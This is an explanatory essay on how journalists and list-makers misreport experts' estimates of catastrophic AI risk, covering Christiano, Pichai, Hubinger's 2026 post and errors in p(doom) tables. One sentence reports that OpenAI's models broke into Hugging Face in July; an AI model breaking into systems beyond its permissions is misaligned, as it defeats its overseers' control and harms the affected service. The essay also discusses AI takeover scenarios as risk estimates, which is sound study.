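Headlines usually give the right number but omit or change what it refers to. Journalists who report a p(doom) often drop the condition or the time horizon, narrow a broad outcome to extinction, keep only the top of a range, give the speaker a grander title, or turn a remark that contained no number into odds. Some of these changes are harmless, but others attribute to a speaker nearly the opposite of what they said, as happened to Sundar Pichai in June 2025.

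### Horizons, ranges and job titles

Headlines can omit an estimate's time horizon. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate in September 2026, McGreevy (2026) kept "within next decade" in the headline of *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, while CBS News left it out of *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

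Coverage tends to reduce a range to its highest figure. In March 2024, Elon Musk put the odds at about 10% or 20%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives his estimate as "as high as 20%", which makes clear that 20% is a maximum. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* gives a flat 20%, and Scribner wrote "around 20%", which makes the top of his range sound like the middle. Scribner's wording is partly justified, since Musk did give a flat 20% in early 2025.

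Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate covered outcomes that included catastrophes humanity might survive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) kept the range but presented it as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". In June 2025 Axios went further, saying that the makers of AI saw "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species". One in five is below the top of Amodei's range, so Axios understated his number while describing a much worse outcome.

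Headlines can also inflate job titles. Fortune (2026) called Lila Ibrahim Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer in its text but "chief AI officer" in its headline, a title that sounds like the person in charge of building the AI. In the headline, Fortune also described her as warning about "the odds" of AI wiping out humanity, although she had declined to go beyond "not zero".

### Paul Christiano's estimates

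The coverage of Paul Christiano is the best case to study because he wrote down what he meant. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. By 2023 he was running a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

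On 24 April 2023 the podcast Bankless released an interview with Paul Christiano that lasted almost two hours. According to the episode listing for *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), about two minutes of it dealt with his odds, in a chapter called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most people dead, and a 50/50 chance of "doom" once AI reaches human level. With that chapter title, the hosts had begun to narrow the outcome to death before any newspaper reported the odds. The title fits the 10–20% figure but not the 50%, which also covers futures in which people survive.

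Three days later Christiano published a post with a longer list of probabilities. He said in a comment that he wrote it largely because he had seen people misinterpret the numbers from a podcast. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover later on, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
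| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of three parts:

22% (takeover) + 9% (most people die without a takeover) + 15% (other ways of messing up) = 46%

The last 15% includes a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and "driving ourselves crazy" during a period of very fast change. If 20 of the 46 points involve the death of most people, then the other 26, more than half of Christiano's "doom", are futures in which most people survive at least the first ten years.

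A little over half of it (24 points) also involves no AI takeover. Christiano thought new technology might speed up change so much that something else kills us soon after AI arrives, and he wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI". The 20% is for "most" humans dying, by which he meant more than half, so even that isn't strictly a probability of extinction. He admitted that he had been imprecise in treating the two as roughly the same.

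He asked readers to treat all of these numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". On different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66% without having learned anything new. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

Replying to comments, Christiano gave another 50% estimate, for the chance of an AI takeover if nobody tried to prevent one. His 22% estimate assumed that people would try. A journalist who wrote only "Christiano: 50%" could have been reporting either of his 50% estimates, which express quite different beliefs.

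### "ChatGPT creator"

On 3 May, six days after the post, the *Independent* put the podcast figure in a headline, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*. The article reported that Christiano saw "a 50/50 chance of doom" once AI reaches and surpasses human cognitive ability (Cuthbertson, 2023).

The number is fine. Christiano had said 50/50 aloud and written 46%, and the gap is meaningless by his own standard.

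Christiano also used the word "doom", and the inverted commas show readers that the term is somebody's. Most people would still take it to mean that everyone dies, and Cuthbertson encouraged that reading by writing of a significant chance that AI would lead to the "destruction of humanity". This is the most misleading change in the *Independent*'s coverage. Christiano put the chance that most people would die at 20%, or 11% if only deaths from a takeover count. The article leaves out the 10–20% from the podcast, which would have let readers correct the mistake. It does quote his remark that many troubles can look like AI's doing simply because they come soon after its arrival. He probably meant this to explain the higher figure, but few readers could have worked that out from the quote.

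Calling Christiano the "ChatGPT creator" also misleads. He left OpenAI in 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Cuthbertson's opening sentence calls him "one of the creators", which is generous but defensible because his research contributed to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Without "one of", readers will imagine that someone who controls the product, like Sam Altman, is admitting that it may destroy the world.

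The headline also omits the condition "once AI reaches human level" and the ten-year period, so it could be read as a forecast about the chatbots people were using in 2023. If Christiano had seen a 60% chance of powerful AI by 2050 (an invented figure), the chance that humanity builds it by then and messes up its future within the following ten years would be 0.60 × 0.46, or about 28%. But he seems to have expected powerful AI eventually, so the missing condition mostly affects when the danger comes. Cuthbertson also states the condition in the article.

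Other outlets reported the same two minutes of conversation differently. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) described Christiano correctly and put the 10–20% chance of a takeover in a summary above the story, but illustrated it with a photograph of Altman, who had said none of this. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* credits Business Insider, but its headline describes Christiano as one of ChatGPT's creators instead of an ex-OpenAI researcher.

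*Fortune* did best because its headline, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023), kept the full range and went on to specify a takeover "with many or most 'humans dead'". *Fortune* readers could have concluded that Christiano believed 10–20% and *Independent* readers that he believed 50%, and both would have been right.

The choice of figure also affects whether Christiano seems to have changed his mind. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk from alignment alone at "like 10% doominess". Someone who compared this with the *Independent*'s headline would think he had become five times as worried. The closest figures in his 2023 post are the 15% and 22% for a takeover, so the real increase was much smaller.

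Journalists have also erred by understating the risk. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complains that an early draft of a 2019 essay by Christiano led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely. The commenter also worries that people who hear a range remember its lowest number. The headlines about Musk erred towards the high end, so there may be no general rule about which end of a range gets reported.

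### Christiano in 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) described a "meaningful risk" that rapidly improving AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He expected humanity to lose control permanently if somebody built superintelligence without better alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" if this happened.

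He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Those odds imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. He again warned that the numbers were a way to communicate his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

The next day Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as warning that "most people could die" but left out both of his conditions. The headline also turned his warning about losing control into one about extinction. Axios had printed both conditional sentences in full the day before.

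Semafor's version is still close to Christiano's view. In 2023 he thought about half of AI takeovers would kill most people within ten years. If he still thought so, his 15% over three years would imply a 7–8% chance that a loss of control in that period would kill most people, which is compatible with Hubinger's more than 10% for extinction over ten years. "Reaffirm" is too strong, since Christiano was making his own argument about a different outcome, but a reader who thought the two men were about equally alarmed wouldn't have been badly wrong.

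Another headline about the same statement narrowed its target. Christiano had written that "the AI industry in general, including OpenAI" was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control*, a repost of another outlet's story, names only OpenAI and attributes the verdict to a board member. Both details are true, but together they suggest that an insider had exposed a failing at one company. Christiano had only just joined, and he was criticising the whole industry.

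### Sundar Pichai's "pretty high"

Pichai argued to Lex Fridman, without giving a number, that the danger was partly self-correcting. He thought that although it is usually hard to get all of humanity working towards one aim, everyone would eventually agree on bringing p(doom) down if it were really high. He called this a "self-modulating aspect".

Pichai was talking about both the "underlying risk", meaning roughly how dangerous AI would be if people didn't respond, and the chance of doom once they do. He was optimistic about the second. To use invented figures, if the underlying risk were 50% and humanity's response prevented nine out of ten of the possible disasters, p(doom) would be 5%. Somebody who believed both figures could consistently call the risk high and themselves an optimist.

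The Lex Fridman Podcast published two versions of Pichai's sentence about the underlying risk, so it is hard to establish what he said. In the main transcript, he is optimistic and thinks the underlying risk "is actually pretty high", but has faith in humanity. The highlight that opens the episode has "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which, taken literally, is a denial.

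The podcast's transcripts carry a warning that they are made by people and may contain errors. Most likely Pichai started to say "but that doesn't mean", abandoned the thought, and said he considered the risk high. His next clause, in which he says "but" and expresses faith in humanity, makes more sense that way. Still, a stumbling spoken sentence is a weak basis for a story about what the head of Google believes.

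Axios shortened Pichai's remark, quoting him as "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios, but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high". If he spoke the words in the highlight, the ellipsis replaced "that doesn't mean I think", the words that make his meaning uncertain. Axios went on to report his argument that humanity would rally.

Windows Central took the quote from Axios. Okemwa's headline, *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, continues with "is 'pretty high'" and adds that Pichai was counting on humanity to rally against "the imminent catastrophe". Pichai had never said that a catastrophe was imminent. Worse, the headline applies "pretty high" to the probability of doom, which he was optimistic about. The second half of the headline mentions humanity's response, but this doesn't correct the error, because Pichai had already taken that response into account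 when he called himself an optimist.

Okemwa's article also obscures the source of another estimate, saying that "multiple reports" suggest a 99.999999% probability that AI could end humanity. There may well have been multiple reports, but they were all repeating one man's estimate, Roman Yampolskiy's. The same site, Windows Central, attributes the number to him in the text of *ChatGPT downplays AI's threat to humanity despite an apparent "99.999999% probability"*.

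In Argentina, El Cronista announced in a headline that Pichai had "confessed" that AI will destroy civilisation, then added a "but" and softened the claim to a high risk. The article correctly reports that he gave no figure. Axios wrote that he had "conceded" the point. Both verbs make him sound as if he were giving up a secret, although he had been explaining why he was hopeful.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, ran the most faithful of the four headlines. *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) kept Pichai's argument, added no odds, and left "pretty high" for the article, where there was room to explain it. But few people who hadn't heard the interview would know what "self-modulating safety theory" meant.

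### A remark about share prices

In November 2025 Pichai told the BBC that no company would be immune if the AI bubble burst. He meant a collapse in investment, as the headline of Axios' *Google CEO* (2025) made clear.

Inside Telecom's *Google CEO Believes ‘Nobody Is Safe’ from AI Doom Theory, Tells BBC* turns this into a warning about the existential dangers of advanced AI, and changes "no company" to "nobody" inside quotation marks. The article then discusses spending on data centres and investors' hopes of profit, probably left over from the original subject. AppleMagazine's *Google CEO Warns That ‘Doomsday’ AI Scenario Cannot Be Ruled Out* makes the same mistake and cites the Australian site News.com.au as its source. Perhaps somebody there called the bursting of the bubble a doomsday scenario, and later writers took the phrase literally.

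These are the worst headlines in this group, because Pichai hadn't given a p(doom). He hadn't mentioned human extinction, but readers were told he was afraid of it.

### Why it happens

The best-documented cause is outlets rewriting each other's stories. TechRadar worked from Business Insider, and the Ghanaian Times' *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reprinted TechRadar's story, so its readers were three steps away from the podcast. Okemwa's quote from Pichai came through Axios, and AppleMagazine's came through News.com.au. Each writer could keep only the qualifications that the previous one had printed. But rewriting doesn't always remove them. The Ghanaian Times restored Christiano's condition directly under its headline, where it told readers that the odds were 50/50 when AI systems reach "human level".

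Rewriting may also explain how Christiano came to be called the "ChatGPT creator". The episode description introduced him as a former team leader at OpenAI, which it called "the creators of ChatGPT" in the same sentence. Someone reading quickly could easily have applied that phrase to him.

Lack of space is a weaker explanation than it seems. The *Independent*'s headline has ten words and *Fortune*'s has 24, so *Fortune* had more room for qualifications. But Okemwa's headline also has 24, and its extra words added a catastrophe that Pichai hadn't predicted. "Ex-OpenAI researcher" and "ChatGPT creator" are both two words, and "Ex-OpenAI researcher sees 50% chance of lasting disaster after human-level AI" is only one word longer than the *Independent*'s headline.

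Editors often write the headlines for reporters' stories, which could explain why the text of several of these articles is more accurate than the headline. Cuthbertson wrote "one of the creators", *Fortune*'s text gave Ibrahim her proper job title, and El Cronista's reporter noted that Pichai hadn't named a figure. The headlines are uncredited, so this explanation is a guess. McGreevy's story appeared under more than one headline, and in a second version the "researcher" becomes a "senior Anthropic official" who "admits" the danger.

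### What a rough headline gets right

A defender of the *Independent* could say that its headline conveyed the main point. A researcher whose work helped make ChatGPT possible thought there was about an even chance that humanity would permanently ruin its future soon after building powerful AI. Most readers in May 2023 had probably never heard that anyone serious believed this. Someone who read only the headline and concluded that an expert was very worried had learned something true and important, and might have learned nothing from a list of seven conditional probabilities.

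Christiano's own comments support this defence. He thought his numbers added little to a few plain statements, one of which was that an AI takeover "is a real thing that could happen", and the headline conveyed that. He might also have said 33% or 66% on another day, so it would be odd to demand more precision from the *Independent* than he claimed for himself.

The defence works less well when readers use the number to choose policies or compare people. A voter who thinks Christiano sees a 50% chance that AI kills everyone might support a complete ban, while one who knows that he put 15% on dystopias and other mistakes without a takeover or mass death might also want rules about how governments and companies use AI. His 50% also looks far more pessimistic than Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, but his 22% for a takeover is only just above Hinton's range for the same outcome. Lists of p(doom)s still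 give Christiano's as 50%.

One reasonable test of a headline is whether the speaker would accept it as a rough summary. Christiano might dislike the *Independent*'s headline, but he could hardly deny having said 50%. He would probably accept Semafor's with a correction. Pichai would have to reject Windows Central's, and the headlines about the BBC interview fail the test completely.

Better headlines wouldn't remove every misunderstanding. LessWrong readers could read all of Christiano's 2026 statement and still disagreed about its tone. One thought he had softened his writing further because of his new position, and another found it "relatively stark and concerned" by his standards. Axios pointed out that researchers inside a lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody else would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Even when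 a newspaper reports the figure, the condition and the date correctly, readers may take the estimate as much more definite than the researcher meant.

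## How did one researcher's "more than 10%" spread in September 2026?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Coxon's post gave no percentage, but it drew more than 150 million views in two days and helped spread Hubinger's number. Most news outlets reported the number correctly. Those that made mistakes usually dropped the "more than", moved the deadline to 2030 or credited the figure to Coxon.

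### The three posts

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that senior researchers who sound sensible in the press had told him privately that they were afraid. Coxon was describing other people's beliefs, and he said only that AI *could* kill everyone, which someone with a p(doom) of 1% could agree with.

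Hubinger replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon but changed the deadline. Coxon's decade ends in about four years, and Hubinger's, on the natural reading, ends in 2036. The "greater than" sign also makes 10% a lower limit, so someone who privately thought 60% could have written the same post.

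Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, posted almost five hours after Hubinger. He wrote in a personal capacity and gave no percentage. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He thought developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology first.

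An editor summarizing this in one sentence could choose from three deadlines, but the only number applied to just one of them.

### From X to the evening news

X encodes the time of each post in its identification number, so the timeline of the first hours is accurate to the minute. All times are US Eastern.

- 8 September, 8:04 pm: Coxon announces his resignation. He also speaks to the *Wall Street Journal* that day.
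- 9:27 pm: Hubinger replies with his figure.
- 9 September, 12:24 am: Yashar Ali (2026), a journalist, repeats the figure on Substack with the "greater than" and the decade intact.
- 2:18 am: Marks posts his warning.
- 3:33 am: The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) appears, with a reminder that the estimate is Hubinger's own and not a company forecast.
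- 6:04 am: VandeHei and Allen publish their story on Axios.
- 9:00 am: Fox Business runs McGreevy's story, with the number in the headline.
- 10:35 am: *Fortune* leads with the resignation instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives*, dates it to Monday, a day early.
- 11:08 am: TheWrap, which covers the entertainment business, also leads with Coxon. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, mentions the current staff as people who agree with him.
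- 4:06 pm: The San Francisco news site SFist publishes Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.
- 5:23 pm: An Associated Press report goes up as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).
- Evening: The story reaches national television in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), which puts the views of Coxon's post at more than 70 million.
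- 10 September, 4:24 pm: The count is above 150 million, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.
- 17 September: The broadcaster Scripps is still explaining the warnings, in an article by Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

Interviewers had meanwhile begun asking other people about the number. *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about it on 9 September, and *Fortune* soon asked Sam Altman about a 10% chance of extinction.

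The view counts in these reports are for Coxon's post, and none of the reports gives a count for Hubinger's. Some writers treated more than 100 million views as more than 100 million people, although one person can view a post several times.

### What the headlines kept

Editors preferred "kill all humans" to the number. The phrase, or something very close to it, is in the headlines at Axios, CBS, Fox Business and SFist, and in PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Axios headline gave no number.

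The table compares what readers would have learned from a headline and its summary, which are all that many of them read. It also includes a Chinese business newsflash, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* ("Anthropic researcher says probability of AI 'exterminating humanity' in next ten years exceeds 10%"), and Chen's (2026) story for the site Auton AI News, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*.

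| Outlet | Speaker | Figure | Horizon | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, VandeHei and Allen | "Anthropic insiders" | None | None | None |
| CBS News | A top Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | None | None |
| Fox Business, McGreevy | An Anthropic researcher | Over 10% | Next decade | None |
| TheWrap, Welch | An ex-employee, with current staff agreeing | None | End of the decade | None |
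| SFist, Maxwell | An Anthropic researcher | 10% | Within 10 years | Current risks are low |
| Auton AI News, Chen | Coxon | 10% in the headline, >10% in the summary | By 2030 | None |
| TMTPost | Hubinger | Over 10% | Next ten years | Risk from current models is low |

The newsflash from Beijing is the most complete entry, and it is only two paragraphs long.

SFist's headline presented Hubinger's lower limit of 10% as his estimate. This is a small error, and Maxwell quotes the ">10%" correctly further down. The summary makes a less obvious error by saying the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger's post didn't include. His odds already account for whatever safeguards he expects people to build.

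Nolan quoted the figure accurately but ignored the "more than" when she compared it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. She called it close to the 10% that the typical respondent gave when asked about humanity losing control of AI. But Hubinger's estimate could be well above 10%, and it covered only ten years, a limit the survey question didn't have, so he may be much more worried than those respondents were.

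CBS and PinkNews wrote of a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Taken literally, this means a chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than a chance that it will do so. Hubinger's wording allowed this reading, since he wrote that AI "could" kill everyone and then that "it" was above 10%. Very few readers probably took it literally.

### Coxon's 10%

Chen's headline gets the speaker, the figure and the deadline wrong, although the article itself gets all three right. Someone apparently merged the statements of Coxon, who was better known and had given a date, and Hubinger, who had given a number.

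The deadline is the worst of the three mistakes. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be a little over 4% by the end of 2030. The headline therefore more than doubles the risk for the next four years. A critical essay from Not-Ship also moved Hubinger's deadline to 2030. *Fortune*'s "by 2030" headline is more defensible, because Forlini was writing about Coxon and attributed no percentage to him.

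The same mix-up about the speaker occurred on television. Geoff Bennett, the host of PBS News Hour, attributed the figure to Coxon when he asked what it means that "he" says there is a "roughly 10 percent chance" that AI ends humanity. His guest, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal*, had just attributed it to one of Anthropic's top scientists, but paraphrased it as something "we think". Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" for the odds. A viewer would have thought that Anthropic had an official p(doom).

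Some outlets also got Hubinger's job wrong. In South Africa, Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) described him as a former employee, when the most newsworthy thing about him was that he was a current one. The Next Web wrongly called him a "serving executive".

Newport, a critic, quotes Hubinger's post accurately in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, but the title presents a warning as a threat. By 17 September, Scripps' summary omitted the number. Brown's article was introduced with the claim that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which might mean by 2030 or by 2036.

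### What they said afterwards

Hubinger clarified that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build increasingly capable successors. Many reports left this out. Maxwell and TMTPost included it on 9 September, and so did City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. The Rundown AI also pointed out that his forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's.

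VandeHei and Allen, The Next Web, Nolan and Chen didn't include Hubinger's view of today's models, though the earliest of these stories may have come out before Hubinger stated it. VandeHei and Allen made much the same point in their own words, writing that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat. On PBS, Ramkumar explained recursive self-improvement without mentioning Hubinger's view.

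Hubinger's clarification is less reassuring than it sounds, because it specifies the source of the danger without lowering his estimate. If nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years (an invented figure), his estimate implies at least about a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives in that time. Still, a reader who hadn't seen the clarification could easily have thought he was afraid of current chatbots.

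Coxon gave further interviews. "The word doom is kind of silly," he said in one of them, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but he added that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction". He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps. This was milder than what he had written the day before, that "neither company is acting responsibly".

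In its response, Anthropic neither adopted nor disputed the number. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks". They also said it wanted the industry to find a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. As Maxwell notes, Anthropic had already called the risk of catastrophe from AI doing its own research low in its August safety report, but with less confidence than before. That assessment fits Hubinger's view of current models but doesn't cover the next ten years.

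### Why this number and not a higher one?

Higher estimates had been public for years. Dario Amodei, Hubinger's chief executive, had given 25% a year earlier, and Daniel Kokotajlo had given 70–80%. Neither drew a similar reaction. Amodei's case is the more useful comparison because he outranks Hubinger at the same company and gave a figure that sounds higher, so the size of the number and the speaker's rank can't fully explain the reaction to Hubinger.

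One difference is that Hubinger said AI could kill all humans, while Amodei said things might go "really, really badly", which could mean almost anything. The newsletter Interconnects credits Hubinger with being clear, even though its author considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Many editors chose the same words for their headlines, which suggests that the wording helped the estimate spread.

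Hubinger's job title probably helped the figure spread too. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, assume "10%" is an expert estimate when it comes from an alignment science lead. That seems likely, but Gold has no survey to support it, and Amodei's title should have had a similar effect.

The resignation wasn't enough to explain the spread either, because people had resigned before without causing an online panic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's post got 150 million in slightly less time,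 about 150 times as many as Sharma's.

No colleague who stayed behind seems to have publicly agreed with Leike or Sharma in such stark terms. Ramkumar told PBS that others at Anthropic could have distanced themselves from Coxon, but that one of its top scientists backed him instead. Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, and Axios wrote that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger's reply also gave reporters a reason to write a second story, even if many readers took it for a gaffe or for marketing before Anthropic's share sale.

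Coxon was also harder to accuse of speaking for financial gain. Axios reported that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Ramkumar went too far in saying that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game", because Coxon still had equity in OpenAI.

Press coverage also helped Coxon's post spread. He talked to the *Wall Street Journal* on the day he resigned and went straight on to a round of interviews. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. A post with national newspaper coverage spreads differently from one that strangers happen to find, and view counts alone can't separate the two.

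The timing may have helped Coxon's post spread, though this is a guess. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow development. In the days before the post, Altman warned of a sobering new phase, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In their story, VandeHei and Allen linked the Anthropic posts to Altman's warnings.

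Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made the audience receptive. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought rapid construction was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. But he reports that opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, when Sharma's warning reached about a million views. The backlash grew after that, but almost certainly not 150-fold.

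His other suggestion is an "availability cascade", the economists' term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it, which makes them repeat it more. Cascades can start for trivial reasons, such as which account shares a post first, and they spread true claims as readily as false ones. This would explain why a very similar warning didn't spread in February but did in September. It would also explain almost any other pattern, so it needs a test. X could check whether Coxon's post gained views faster after 9:27 pm, when Hubinger added his number.

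## What goes wrong when the numbers are listed side by side?

Lists of p(doom) values put answers to different questions in one column, so readers see disagreements that may not exist and miss real ones. The lists also contain factual errors. Wikipedia's table dates a 2011 estimate to 2025, and in both August 2025 and March 2026 it gave Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) as 50% while citing an article that reported 20%. Journalists and academics copy from these lists, sometimes including the errors.

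### Who compiles the lists

Volunteer editors compile Wikipedia's table, which had 39 entries in early November 2026. The table has no stated rule for inclusion, but an entry seems to need a fairly well-known person and a source that gives a figure. It includes researchers and executives, but also two technology journalists and the streamer Destiny. Four entries cite Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates*, so one host's choice of guests affects who appears. People nobody has asked are missing, as are most people who think the question is silly. The number of entries above 50% is therefore a bad measure of expert opinion.

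Some entries weren't probabilities of catastrophe. A March 2026 copy of the article *P(doom)* lists the writer Roko Mijic at −60% to −50%. A probability can't be negative, though he may have meant that AI makes doom less likely. An August 2025 copy lists the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0%, with a note that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. Someone could hold that view and still think extinction likely. Editors have since removed both entries.

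The campaign group PauseAI links each percentage on its list to a source. It warns that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". An older version of the page started with the lowest estimate, Yann LeCun's, but the current one starts with the highest, Roman Yampolskiy's. The French edition, Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists"), starts with LeCun. Despite its title, it includes Elon Musk and the former regulator Lina Khan.

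PauseAI's current page also lists familiar dangers among the names, including shark attacks, a gunshot wound to the chest and Russian roulette. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette has a 1 in 6 chance (about 17%) of killing the player, and ten pulls, with a spin before each, have about an 84% chance. These comparisons help readers imagine the size of a number, but they put known frequencies next to personal guesses. They also put the risk from a year of BASE jumping next to estimates with no time limit.

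The order of the list depends on choices that few readers will notice. PauseAI seems to order ranges by their midpoints, which puts Jan Leike's 10–90% next to Emad Mostaque's 50%. It places machine-learning researchers by the mean of their survey answers, roughly level with Musk. If it used the median of 5%, they would fall below Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and statistician Nate Silver. PauseAI does give the medians in a note.

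News outlets mostly make shorter lists from material others have collected. Scribner's Axios explainer links to PauseAI for the range of opinion and, for Musk and Dario Amodei, to a LinkedIn post by Axios' own chief executive about an Axios column. Shendruk printed a table of five people under the heading "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)".

### Checking Wikipedia's table

The percentages in the current table mostly match their sources, but several entries have the wrong date or describe something other than the person's own estimate.

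| Person | Entry | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | c. 5–50%, May 2025 | An interview from May 2011 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90%, August 2022 | The range of opinions he had sympathy for |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25%, September 2025 | 25% in September 2025; the range is from 2023 |
| Marc Andreessen | 0%, June 2024 | A magazine article from March 2024 |
| Toby Ord | 10%, October 2023 | A book from 2020 |
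| Jan Leike | 10–90%, July 2023 | A news article from December 2023 |

Legg's entry is the most misleading. The table lists him as Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind and dates his estimate to 23 May 2025, so it looks like a recent opinion from a senior person at a frontier lab. He gave it 14 years earlier, before Google owned DeepMind. The date in the table is the day a Wikipedia editor looked up the interview. Andreessen's date is also the day an editor looked up the source.

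The entry also leaves out what Legg was estimating. The interviewer had asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Legg gave his range for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, which he distinguished from extinction within a million years. His range therefore assumed that human-level AI had been built and, if he answered the question as asked, built badly. Without those conditions, his p(doom) would have been lower, perhaps much lower.

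Leike's July date probably comes from swapping the day and month in an American date. The older copies cite the Fast Company article for his figure. The article came out on 7 December 2023, which Americans write as 12/7, but Wikipedia's reference dates it to 12 July. The entries for Dan Hendrycks and Grady Booch cite the same article with its December date. So the table is no evidence that Leike gave his range in July.

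Neither older copy has a date column. Editors added one later, presumably to make the table more informative, but it introduced a new kind of error.

Older copies of the table list Karnofsky at 50%, a doubtful figure cited to a *Spectator* article. The current table cites a better source, his own 2022 post, but wrongly lists 10–90% as his estimate. That was the range of opinions he considered reasonable, and it would include people who put the odds at 15% or 85%. A footnote quotes his sentence, so careful readers can find the mistake, but anyone who only scans the column will think that Karnofsky and Leike gave the same answer.

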